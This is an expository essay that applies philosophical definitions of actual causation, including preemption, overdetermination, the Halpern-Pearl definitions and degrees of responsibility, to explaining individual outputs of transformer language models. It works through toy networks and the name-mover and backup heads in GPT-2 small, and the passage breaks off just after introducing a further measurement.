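# Actual causation, preemption and overdetermination in explaining a neural network's individual outputs

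## A single output as an event with causes

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and its causes. It concerns, for example, whether these faulty brakes caused this crash, rather than whether faulty brakes cause crashes in general. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have tried for decades to say exactly when it holds, and most of the difficulty comes from two patterns. In preemption, one cause produces the event and also stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it. In overdetermination, several causes act together although fewer of them would have been enough.

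Researchers who study the insides of neural networks run into the same patterns when they ask why a network gave one output on one input. They usually remove a part and see whether the output changes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this to a language model at Google DeepMind and found that when they removed one layer's attention, a later layer often compensated for much of the effect. They left open whether the output should be attributed to the layer that contributes to it in the intact network or to the parts that compensate once that layer is gone, and suggested that theories of actual causation might help answer this.

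### From prompt to next token

A language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer.

A forward pass is one run of the computation, from text to scores. In GPT-2 small, a lookup table called the embedding turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. The vectors then go through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token's vector separately.

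A transformer is fairly easy to analyze in parts because its components add to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that every head and every MLP adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. The stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. Components are said to "read" from the stream and "write" to it. After the last layer, the network rescales the sum at the final token (normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one number, a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. The program running the model then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to those probabilities.

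For the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the sensible next token is Mary, and the obvious wrong one is John. The logit margin is the logit of the model's answer minus the logit of a specified alternative, here Mary's minus John's. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report an average margin of 2.57 for GPT-2 small on prompts of this pattern. Because softmax exponentiates logits, a margin of 2.57 makes Mary about thirteen times as probable as John.

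The stream is a sum, so the margin is very nearly a sum as well. A component's contribution to the margin is the dot product of what it wrote at the final token and the difference between the unembedding vectors (Mary's minus John's). These contributions add up exactly only if one freezes the normalization scale, which depends on the whole stream, at its actual value. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by this dot product and notes that the sums need not match the effects of actual interventions.

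### A causal model with no unknowns

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that relate their values. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, from endogenous variables, whose values the equations determine. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. If the model has no feedback loops, each context has exactly one solution, found by working through the equations in order.

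A forward pass fits this description. McGrath and colleagues take the prompt as the context, the activations and logits as the endogenous variables, and the network's own arithmetic as the equations. (If the program draws the next token at random, the draw is another exogenous variable.) To intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation with a constant and recomputes everything downstream. They note that this describes the network's computation and leaves open whether the network has learned a causal model of the world.

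Someone explaining a car crash has to guess at the equations, but an analyst explaining a neural network's output has every parameter, can read every variable at once and can rerun the same occasion with one thing altered as often as she likes. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, draw the same contrast between neural networks and the human brain. The analyst still lacks a sensible list of variables, because the network has an enormous number of them and only the inputs and outputs have an obvious meaning.

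So she has to choose how finely to divide the network into components, which can be attention heads, MLP layers, neurons or learned features (meaningful directions in the activations, identified by a separately trained network). McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers and conceded that this was probably too coarse. The choice can change which components count as causes. If two heads in one layer duplicate each other, removing the layer may change the answer even though removing either head alone does not.

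### Stating the event

In Halpern's framework, the thing to be explained must be a statement that is true or false in the causal model, such as "variable X has value x", or a combination of such statements. Several such statements are true of a single forward pass, so "What caused the output?" has no answer until we specify which one to explain.

"The top next token is Mary" is a yes-or-no event that involves all 50,256 rivals. "Mary outscores John" is a weaker event. "The margin is 2.57" reports a quantity. Treated as an event, it is very fragile, since it stops being true if the margin slips to 2.56, and almost every component that contributes to the final stream will count among its causes. "The margin is at least 2" falls between the last two, and the analyst has to choose the threshold.

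Why the model answered Mary and why Mary won by so much are best seen as different questions. The first treats the answer as a yes-or-no event, and the second is answered by measuring how much each component moves the margin. One might object that only the second kind of explanation suits a network, whose quantities are all continuous. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers this objection and is not persuaded. Researchers who measure continuous effects usually keep only the components above a threshold, which gives them a yes-or-no list. Redundancy also remains a problem, because two components that do the same job can each show a tiny effect.

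### This prompt and prompts like it

Halpern's examples of general causation are claims like "smoking causes lung cancer". Actual causation concerns particular cases, such as whether David's thirty years of smoking caused the cancer he got last year. The general claim can be true even if something else caused David's cancer.

An attention head's average effect can differ from its effect on a particular prompt. If a head adds 1 to the margin on half of all Mary-and-John prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it changes the margin on every prompt. A head with a large average effect may also have no effect on a particular prompt.

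This matters because most work on circuits, sets of components that together carry out a task, averages over many prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent within a task, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as removing another task's. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent within it. A component can therefore be in a task's circuit because it supports nearly everything the model does, which does little to explain why the model completed this prompt with "Mary".

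Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the Mary-and-John task one prompt at a time and found distinct circuits for distinct prompt formats. GPT-2's circuits changed with the order of the names, and those of Pythia, another small open model, changed with minor rewording. At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, likewise draw a graph for one target token on one prompt, and separately study the connections that hold across prompts. Both methods are for explaining a single occasion, but neither defines cause. Franco and colleagues trace what makes heads attend where they do, while Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed.

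### Ablation, total effect and direct effect

To ablate a component is to replace its output during the forward pass with some other value. Three replacements are common.

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros. Mueller notes that researchers mostly regard it as unprincipled, because zero may be a value the component never takes, except with learned features that are off by default.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a sample of text. The average can be unnatural too: if the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, the mean sits at the centre, where no input ever puts them.
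- Resample ablation, or activation patching, puts in the value the component had on another input, for instance the same prompt with different names. That value is one the network really produces, but it depends on the input it came from, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

Patching can also go in two directions, putting a value from the altered prompt into a run on the original or the reverse. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that patching in the two directions measures different quantities, because a component's effect depends on the state of everything around it. The two directions ranked the heads almost identically when the paired prompts differed by a single word (a rank correlation of 0.996), but on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 medium the correlation was 0.15.

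There is a second choice to make, about what happens downstream. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when everything after the component recomputes. The direct effect is the change when everything after it stays at its original value. In the notation of McGrath and colleagues, with $Y$ the output, $u$ the context, $Z$ the component and $M$ all the other variables between input and output:

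$$\text{total effect} = Y(u \mid do(Z=z')) - Y(u)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(u \mid do(Z=z',\ M=m(u))) - Y(u)$$

Here $do(Z=z')$ means setting $Z$ to $z'$ by hand, and $m(u)$ is the value the other variables had on the unaltered run.

A made-up network with three components shows how much the two can differ. Ignoring normalization, each component adds a single number to the Mary-minus-John margin. Head A writes $a = 3$ on this prompt. Head B, one layer later, writes $b = 2 - a/2$, so it writes more when A writes less. Here it writes 0.5. MLP C cancels a fifth of what the heads have written, so $c = -(a+b)/5 = -0.7$. The margin is 3 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 2.8, so Mary scores higher than John. We can now zero each component in turn.

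| Zeroed | Margin, rest recomputes | Total effect | Margin, rest held | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −3.0 |
| B | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| C | 3.5 | +0.7 | 3.5 | +0.7 |

Without A, B's contribution rises from 0.5 to 2 and C's opposing contribution shrinks from 0.7 to 0.4. These changes restore 1.8 of the 3 points that A had supplied. If B and C had kept their original values, the margin would have fallen below zero and the output would have been "John".

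Real networks show the same gap. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined the 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) with the largest direct effect on multiple-choice answers in DeepMind's Chinchilla model, and found that total effect tracked direct effect "only somewhat". The top two by direct effect had much smaller total effects. Some of that gap is expected because a component can also act through others. Only components at the final token position can affect the output directly, while those at earlier positions must act through an attention head.

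In the original papers, Mueller calls the change after patching one component its *indirect* effect, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the result of changing the whole input the *total* effect.

### The but-for test

Lawyers ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. Halpern adapts this test to causal models. In a given context, $X = x$ is a but-for cause of an event if both actually hold and setting $X$ to some other value $x'$ would make the event false. Everything downstream of $X$ is recomputed after the change, so the test is a yes-or-no version of the total effect.

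In the three-component network, with zero as the alternative value, the but-for causes depend on which event is being explained. No component is a but-for cause of "Mary outscores John", since Mary still outscores John in every row of the table. Only head A is a but-for cause of "the margin is at least 2". All three components are but-for causes of "the margin is 2.8".

The but-for test is useless if $x'$ can be any value. A head at the final token adds its output straight to the stream, so replacing that output with a large enough vector pointing towards John would flip the answer, whichever head it came from. Every such head would then be a but-for cause. Halpern's models avoid this by listing the possible values of each variable in advance, and for a network that list is in effect the choice of ablation. Two analysts can therefore both apply the test correctly and disagree, because one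 uses zeros and the other uses values from other prompts.

A deeper problem remains even when everyone agrees on the ablation. Suppose two attention heads, P and Q, each write 3 on this prompt into a direction of the residual stream that only a later MLP reads. The MLP adds their sum to Mary's logit, up to a maximum of 3. The rest of the network gives John a lead of 1, so Mary's margin is min(3, 3 + 3) − 1 = 2, and the answer is Mary.

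Zeroing head P leaves the margin at min(3, 3) − 1 = 2, and zeroing head Q does the same. Zeroing both lowers it to −1, and the answer becomes John. Neither head is therefore a but-for cause of "Mary outscores John", or even of "the margin is 2". Each head's direct effect is also zero, because the heads affect the output only through the MLP. The MLP does pass the but-for test, so an analyst relying on these tests would identify it as a cause of the answer "Mary" but conclude that neither P nor Q caused the MLP's output.

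Removing heads P and Q together flips the answer. Removing P, Q and an idle third head would flip it too, so a rule that counts any such set as a cause needs at least a condition that excludes heads that play no part. The formal definitions of actual cause include such a condition.

In a quite different network, Q sits in a later layer and writes 3 when P's contribution is missing and nothing otherwise. Gong and colleagues describe backup heads in GPT-2 small that behave roughly like this. Zeroing P leaves the margin at 2 because Q then writes 3. Zeroing Q leaves it at 2 because Q was writing nothing. Zeroing both gives −1. The saturating network gives the same results, so ablation cannot distinguish the two, although in this one P produced Mary on the actual run without any help from Q.

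## Definitions of actual causation, tested on five small networks

The but-for test misses heads P and Q because it changes only the candidate cause and lets everything else follow. Most definitions of actual cause fix this by letting the analyst also change or freeze something else, but they differ on what that can be. Five networks, each small enough to work through by hand, show where this difference matters. Their variables are either on (1) or off (0), and the event to explain is always that Y is on.

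1. Overdetermination: $Y = A \lor B$, with A and B both on. Two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down.
2. Preemption: $H = B \land \lnot S$ and $Y = S \lor H$, with S and B both on, so that H is off. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle (S and B). Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock gets there first and the bottle shatters (Y). H stands for Billy's rock hitting the intact bottle, which it would have done if Suzy had not thrown.
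3. Double prevention: $D = \lnot K$ and $Y = \lnot D$, with K on. D would switch Y off, and K switches D off.
4. A vote: eleven people vote yes, and the motion passes (Y) if at least six do.
5. The boulder, a story by the philosopher Ned Hall: $B = A$ and $Y = \lnot(A \land \lnot B)$, with A on. A boulder rolls towards a hiker (A), she ducks (B), and she survives (Y).

K passes the but-for test in network 3, since turning K off turns D on and Y off. No variable passes it in networks 1, 2 and 4. In network 5 the ducking passes and the boulder does not, because the hiker would also survive if there were no boulder. The boulder result matches common sense, but by common sense Suzy's throw is also a cause of the shattering and Billy's is not.

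### Chains of dependence, and influence

In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis started from Hume's remark that without the cause the effect would never have existed. In the resulting theory, as Baltimore (2011) states it, an event e causally depends on a distinct event c if e would not have occurred had c not occurred, and c causes e if a chain of such dependences runs from c to e.

Chains of dependence handle some cases of preemption. Suppose we add a relay R on Suzy's side of network 2, so that $R = S$ and $Y = R \lor H$, and keep $H = B \land \lnot S$. If we turn R off while S stays on, H stays off, so Y goes off. Y therefore depends on R, and R depends on S, which makes S a cause even though Y does not depend on S directly. But if the backup takes its input from the relay instead, with $H = B \land \lnot R$, turning R off turns H on. Y then stays on, so there is no chain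 from S to Y. The rock-throwing story has this second structure, since Billy's rock fails to hit the bottle only because Suzy's has already hit it. The original network 2 has no relay and no such chain.

The boulder example has the opposite problem. The hiker's ducking depends on the boulder and the hiker's survival depends on ducking, so by the chain rule the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

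According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led Lewis to revise his theory fairly radically. *Causation as Influence* (2000) compares whole ranges of alterations to events. An alteration of an event is the event itself or a slightly different version of it, such as the same vase shattering a millisecond later. In the definition quoted by Goh (2020), C influences E if a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of C would have been accompanied by alterations of E, at least some of which differ from one another. C causes E if it influences E directly or through a chain. If Suzy had thrown a slightly heavier rock, the bottle would have broken differently, whereas a heavier rock from Billy would have made no difference. Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, notes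 that Lewis restricts the theory to deterministic worlds. The theory can still be applied to a forward pass, which is deterministic.

In the five networks, the only alteration is switching a component on or off, so influence gives the same verdicts as chains of dependence. But activations come in degrees, so influence can also be tested with smaller changes. If head P writes 2.9 instead of 3, the MLP in the saturating network is still at its maximum and Mary's margin stays at 2. In the backup network, Q writes only when P's contribution is missing, so Q still writes nothing and the margin drops to 1.9. Influence can therefore be used to distinguish two networks that give the same results under ablation, though on this definition neither head of the saturating network is a cause.

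### Dependence and production

Hall drew a different conclusion from such cases. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), report his suggestion that there are two concepts of causation, dependence and production. Dependence is the but-for relation. Production holds when one event helps to bring another about, and it is transitive, so it passes along a chain. Dependence is not transitive. Hall was responding to a tension between two things people want from a theory, that causation should be transitive and that an event's failure to happen can count as a cause.

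In the production sense, A and B each caused Y in network 1, every voter helped to pass the motion, and Suzy, not Billy, shattered the bottle. K did not produce Y in network 3, because it only stopped something that would have stopped Y. Y still depends on K, so separating production from dependence gives two answers, and one can report both. In network 5 the boulder produced the ducking, but the ducking only kept the boulder from doing harm, so the chain of production ends there. Survival does not depend on the boulder either, so the boulder is not a cause in either sense.

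The drawback is that an input-output table alone can't establish production. Without D, the equations of network 3 reduce to $Y = K$, the same equation that would describe K turning Y on. Whether a component produced an output or released it from suppression therefore depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern and Pearl think one notion of causation is enough, because the two halves of their central clause already partly capture dependence and production.

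### Changing other variables: the 2005 definition

Halpern and Pearl test the candidate cause under a contingency, which sets other variables to values that need not be their actual ones. The notation $(M,\vec u) \models \varphi$ means "φ is true in model $M$ and context $\vec u$", and $[\vec X \leftarrow \vec x']\varphi$ means "φ would be true if someone set $\vec X$ to $\vec x'$". An arrow over a letter means it can stand for several variables at once. $\vec X = \vec x$ is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold.

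- AC1: $(M,\vec u) \models (\vec X = \vec x) \land \varphi$. The candidate and the event both actually happened.
- AC2: the endogenous variables divide into two groups, $\vec Z$ (which includes $\vec X$) and $\vec W$, and there are values $\vec x'$ and $\vec w'$ such that both of these formulas are true in $(M,\vec u)$:
  - (a) $[\vec W \leftarrow \vec w', \vec X \leftarrow \vec x']\lnot\varphi$. If the candidate changes and the contingency is in place, the event does not happen.
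  - (b) $[\vec Z' \leftarrow \vec z^*, \vec W' \leftarrow \vec w', \vec X \leftarrow \vec x]\varphi$, for every subset $\vec W'$ of $\vec W$ and every subset $\vec Z'$ of $\vec Z$, where $\vec z^*$ are the actual values. If the candidate keeps its actual value, the event still happens under any part of the contingency, even when some of the remaining variables go back to what they actually were.
- AC3: no smaller part of $\vec X$ satisfies AC1 and AC2.

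AC2(a) applies the but-for test under a contingency. On its own, it would count far too many things as causes, because an analyst can make almost anything matter by changing enough other variables. AC2(b) rules out contingencies that would change the outcome by themselves. AC3 removes unnecessary parts of a proposed cause, such as the third head in the saturating network.

In network 1, A is a cause of Y, with B off as the contingency. If A is off too, Y is off, which satisfies (a). If A is on, Y is on whether B is on or off, which satisfies (b). By symmetry, B is also a cause.

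In network 2, Suzy's throw passes with the contingency B off, because Y then goes on and off with S. Billy's throw fails, so it is not a cause. With the contingency S off, it meets (a), because Y is off when B is also off. But (b) requires B to be enough for Y with S off and H set back to its actual value. That value is off, and Y is off when S and H are both off. Adding H to the contingency does not help, because (a) would then require H to be off, and (b) would fail again.

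In network 4, if five of the other voters switch to no, the voter being tested decides a 6–5 result. As long as she votes yes, the motion passes however many of those five switch. The same holds for each of the eleven voters, so each is a cause. K in network 3 is a but-for cause, and but-for causes need no contingency.

The boulder is not a cause in network 5, because when A is off, Y is on whatever B does, so (a) can never hold. Halpern and Pearl get the same result in a medical example with the same equations. One dose of a treatment is harmless and two are lethal. Monday's doctor treats Billy, so Tuesday's doctor does not. Monday's treatment causes the lack of treatment on Tuesday, which causes Billy to be alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment does not cause him to be alive, since he would also have been alive without it. Causation is therefore not transitive under this definition.

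Halpern and Pearl added the phrase "every subset $\vec W'$" to AC2(b) in 2005 to fix a problem with their 2001 definition. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires his own gun and kills a prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading was a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. The 2005 definition also requires the prisoner to die if C does not fire and B still does not shoot. He would have lived in that case, so A's loading is not a cause.

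### Freezing other variables: the 2015 definition

By 2015 critics had found more cases of this sort, and Halpern restricted the contingencies instead of adding further checks. The analyst may still intervene on other variables, but only to hold them at the values they actually had. AC1 and AC3 stay as they were, and AC2 becomes

$$\text{AC2}(a^m):\quad \text{if } (M,\vec u) \models \vec W = \vec w,\ \text{ then } (M,\vec u) \models [\vec X \leftarrow \vec x', \vec W \leftarrow \vec w]\lnot\varphi$$

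for some set of variables $\vec W$ and some alternative value $\vec x'$. In words, there is some set of variables such that, if they stay as they were and the candidate changes, the event does not happen. Such a frozen set is a witness. AC2(b) is no longer necessary, since a contingency made only of actual values cannot disturb the event by itself. Halpern proves that the new definition is stricter than the old, in that whatever belongs to a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under the 2005 one.

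Network 2 shows why freezing works for preemption. H was actually off, so we hold it off. If we then turn S off, Y turns off, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because turning B off leaves S on, and S alone keeps Y on whatever else we freeze. It is not part of a cause either, because any set that flips Y must contain S, and S is enough by itself.

All of this depends on H. A model with only the two throws and the shattering is network 1, $Y = S \lor B$, in which Suzy's and Billy's throws play symmetric roles. Halpern and Pearl conclude that identifying one candidate as the cause and the other as a preempted backup requires a model with a variable whose value depends on which of them produced the effect. In a court case about a shooting, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered.

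It matters that we can hold H fixed without changing B. A but-for test that can remove several things at once is no substitute, because it returns the pair in both networks. Removing both throws prevents the shattering, just as removing both matches saves the forest. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) ran an algorithm that lists every cause in the rock-throwing model. With Billy's miss held fixed, it returned Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit, and nothing Billy did.

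Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe an automated decision with the same structure. A bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still rejected her, and with a better score she would still have been rejected, so neither her sex nor her credit passes the but-for test. But she did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and change her sex, she gets the loan. Her sex corresponds to S, her credit to B and the failed check to H.

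In network 1, the 2015 definition gives a weaker result for each candidate than the 2005 definition. With A off and B held at its actual value, Y stays on, and there is no other variable to hold fixed. Y goes off only when A and B both change, so the cause is the pair $A = 1 \land B = 1$, and A and B are each part of a cause. Likewise, in the vote, any six voters could have defeated the motion by switching and no five could, so every set of six is a cause, giving 462 causes of one result.

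Halpern counts the difference in favour of the new definition, which can distinguish a fire that either match could have started from one that needed both. When the fire needs both, each match is a but-for cause. But the definition sometimes says "part of a cause" where ordinary speech would say "cause". The result also depends on how finely the model describes the fire. We can split the fire into three variables, for a fire from A alone, a fire from B alone and a fire from both, with Y on if any of them is. The first two were off. If we hold them off and turn A off, the "both" variable goes off and so does Y, which makes A a cause by itself. A network could easily contain a neuron that fires only when two heads are both active, so an analyst who moves from heads to neurons may find that a head that was only part of a cause is now a cause by itself.

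The restriction also removes some false causes. If A beats B by 17 votes to 2, the 2005 definition counts A's voters as causes of the victory, but not B's. If there is also a third candidate for whom nobody votes, B's two voters become causes of A's victory too, because the definition can now consider a contingency in which eight of A's voters switch to the third candidate. Under the 2015 definition, B's voters are never causes of the victory. Similarly, if a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, his act is a cause of the victim's survival under the 2005 definition, but under the 2015 definition it is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint.

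Freezing variables can also make something count as a cause when intuitively it isn't one. An engineer flips a switch, and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. If the model has a variable for the train being on the left-hand track, we can hold it at "no" and undo the flip, and then the train never arrives. The flip therefore counts as a cause of the arrival. If B is always on, network 2 has the same equations, with H on exactly when S is off and Y on when S or H is on. Halpern rejects the train's witness because it is less normal than what actually happened. But Suzy's witness is also strange, since in it Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle and misses.

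### Necessary members of sufficient sets

Lawyers have an older test for cases like two fires that reach a house together. The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set) counts a condition as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held, were together enough for the outcome, and would not have been enough without that condition.

Each match in network 1 is such a set by itself. In the vote, any six yes votes were enough to carry the motion and five would not have been, so each voter is a cause. Preemption is harder, because a loose reading of the test also counts Billy's perfect throw as a cause, since the bottle shatters whenever he throws, whatever Suzy does.

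Sander Beckers defines "enough" more strictly. As Woydt and colleagues explain his terms, conditions are directly sufficient for a variable's value if its equation gives that value whenever they hold, and strongly sufficient if a series of direct steps leads from them to the outcome. B can lead to Y only by turning H on, and H was off, so Billy's throw is ruled out. S is directly sufficient for Y, so it is not ruled out. In network 3, K is sufficient for D to be off, which is sufficient for Y.

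Whether the boulder is a cause depends on whether these steps can be chained. The boulder is sufficient for the ducking and the ducking is sufficient for survival, so if sufficiency is transitive, the boulder is a cause, as it was for Lewis. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) built a definition on the NESS test and gave conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition. Those conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had discussed, including the two doses of medicine, so the boulder is not a cause under his definition.

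We could exclude the boulder by requiring that a candidate's absence would not also have been sufficient for the outcome, but this requirement would have to apply only along the route by which the candidate actually worked. Otherwise it would exclude Suzy's throw too, because Billy would still have shattered the bottle without her throw.

### Degree of responsibility

Under the 2005 definition, every yes voter is a cause of the result in both an 11–0 vote and a 6–5 vote, though intuitively each of them matters much more at 6–5. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* quantifies this difference as a degree of responsibility. The degree is 0 for a candidate that is not a cause and $1/(k+1)$ for one that is, where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the event depends on the candidate.

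In a 6–5 vote, no other vote has to change for a yes vote to be decisive, so $k = 0$ and each yes voter has degree 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others must switch before one vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) extends this to a vote of 1001–0, where each voter has degree 1/501. In network 1, the two matches have degree 1/2 each and K has degree 1.

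Suzy's degree depends on whether we allow a world in which Billy throws, Suzy does not and Billy still misses. If we do, we can freeze H at its actual value, so $k = 0$ and her degree is 1. If we don't, we have to turn Billy's throw off instead, which changes one variable and makes her degree 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* likewise makes her degree depend on which settings the model allows.

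This number depends on how many variables have to change, not on how much each contributes. Suppose one voter casts eight votes as a block and a smaller voter sides with him. The large voter is decisive and has degree 1. The small one has degree 1/2, because he would be decisive if the large voter split his block 4–4. He would still have 1/2 if he held a single vote and the other held 1,000. Likewise, a head that writes almost nothing can have degree 1/2 next to a head that contributes nearly all of the margin, as long as the analyst may set the large head to any value. A measure of how far each head moves the margin would put the two much further apart.

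Responsibility also assumes that the analyst knows all the relevant facts. When she doesn't, Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what she knows. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) gives an example in which ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. An analyst who can read every activation in a network has the relevant facts, so she needs only responsibility.

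### The verdicts, and heads P and Q again

The table shows whether each definition counts the main candidate or candidates in each network as causes. "Sufficient set" means the NESS test with direct sufficiency and chained steps.

| Definition | 1: A | 2: S | 2: B | 3: K | 4: one voter | 5: boulder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test (dependence) | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Chains of dependence, or influence | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
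| Production | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 2005 definition | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| 2015 definition | only with B | yes | no | yes | only in a set of six | no |
| Sufficient set | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 or 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |

Ablation gave the same results for the network in which heads P and Q saturate an MLP and the network in which Q is a backup for P. The 2015 definition distinguishes them because its witness can include any set of downstream components, held fixed at their actual values, whereas measuring a total effect holds none of them fixed and measuring a direct effect holds all of them fixed.

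In the backup network both of those effects are zero for P. But if we hold only Q at its actual output of 0 and let the MLP recompute, zeroing P gives a margin of min(3, 0 + 0) − 1 = −1 and the answer changes to John, so P is a cause of "Mary outscores John". Zeroing Q changes nothing, whatever we hold, because Q was already writing 0. In the saturating network Q actually wrote 3, so zeroing P while holding Q at 3 leaves the margin at 2, and the cause is P and Q together. A network with three components has few sets of components to hold, but the number of sets doubles with each component added.

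Philosophers have tested these definitions mostly on variables that are either on or off, but activations can take many values. In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) complain that researchers tend to adjust a definition until it fits the known examples, then wait for the next counterexample. They add that there is less evidence of how well the definitions match intuition when variables take more than two values. Their own account weighs all the alternative states of a network together instead of looking for one contingency, and gives each cause a strength. They illustrate it with a toy image classifier.

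An example from Halpern shows how much the extra values can matter. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 are enough, the case is like network 1, where each is a cause under the 2005 definition but only the two together are under the 2015 one. If it takes 80, A is a cause under both definitions, since B's 60 would not have been enough. Under the 2005 definition, B is also a cause if A could have dumped 50 kilograms, because B's 60 would then make the difference, but not if A could only have dumped 100 or nothing. The same problem arises when two heads feed a threshold. Under the 2005 definition, an analyst who only zeroes heads will leave out the weaker head, and one who also patches in intermediate activations will count it, while under the 2015 definition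 neither will count it as a cause.

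## Name-mover heads and their backups in GPT-2 small

The best-documented case of preemption in a language model involves the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes prompts like this one, a task they call indirect object identification. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 such prompts, the correct name beat the repeated one 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56. (The average of 2.57 that Gong and colleagues report comes from a single template.)

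One way to do the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together do roughly this. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (S for the subject, John) carry this information to the final token, where it makes later heads attend less to John. Three name-mover heads then attend mainly to Mary and copy her name into the residual stream, which raises its logit.

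The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero). On the task's prompts, the more one of them attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

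### How the backups came to light

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then reran the original prompt with one head's output replaced by its output from the copy, holding all other heads at their original outputs and letting the MLPs recompute. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the margin a lot, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

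To check that they had not missed other heads doing the same job, they removed all three name movers together and recomputed everything downstream. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names, so that the head still contributed whatever is common to all names but no longer favoured Mary. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5%.

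With the name movers still knocked out, Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching and found that other heads were now writing Mary's name. They called the eight with the largest direct effect backup name movers. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), which reproduced the backup effect with its own group ablations, lists them as 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two mostly copy John. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards redundancy, but they did not test this.

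Gong and colleagues repeated the ablations using zeros instead of averages, on four samples of 96 prompts. They call the three name movers the primary heads.

| Heads removed | Separate effects on the margin, summed | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primaries | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the primary name-mover heads lowers the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well lowers it to 1.27 on average, though the model still gets 71% of the prompts right. This total drop is 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each of the eleven heads alone, whereas for a random set of eleven heads the two are about equal. Removing the four S-inhibition heads lowers the margin by about as much (1.31), presumably because the primary and backup heads both rely on them.

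Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group writes directly towards Mary and away from John.

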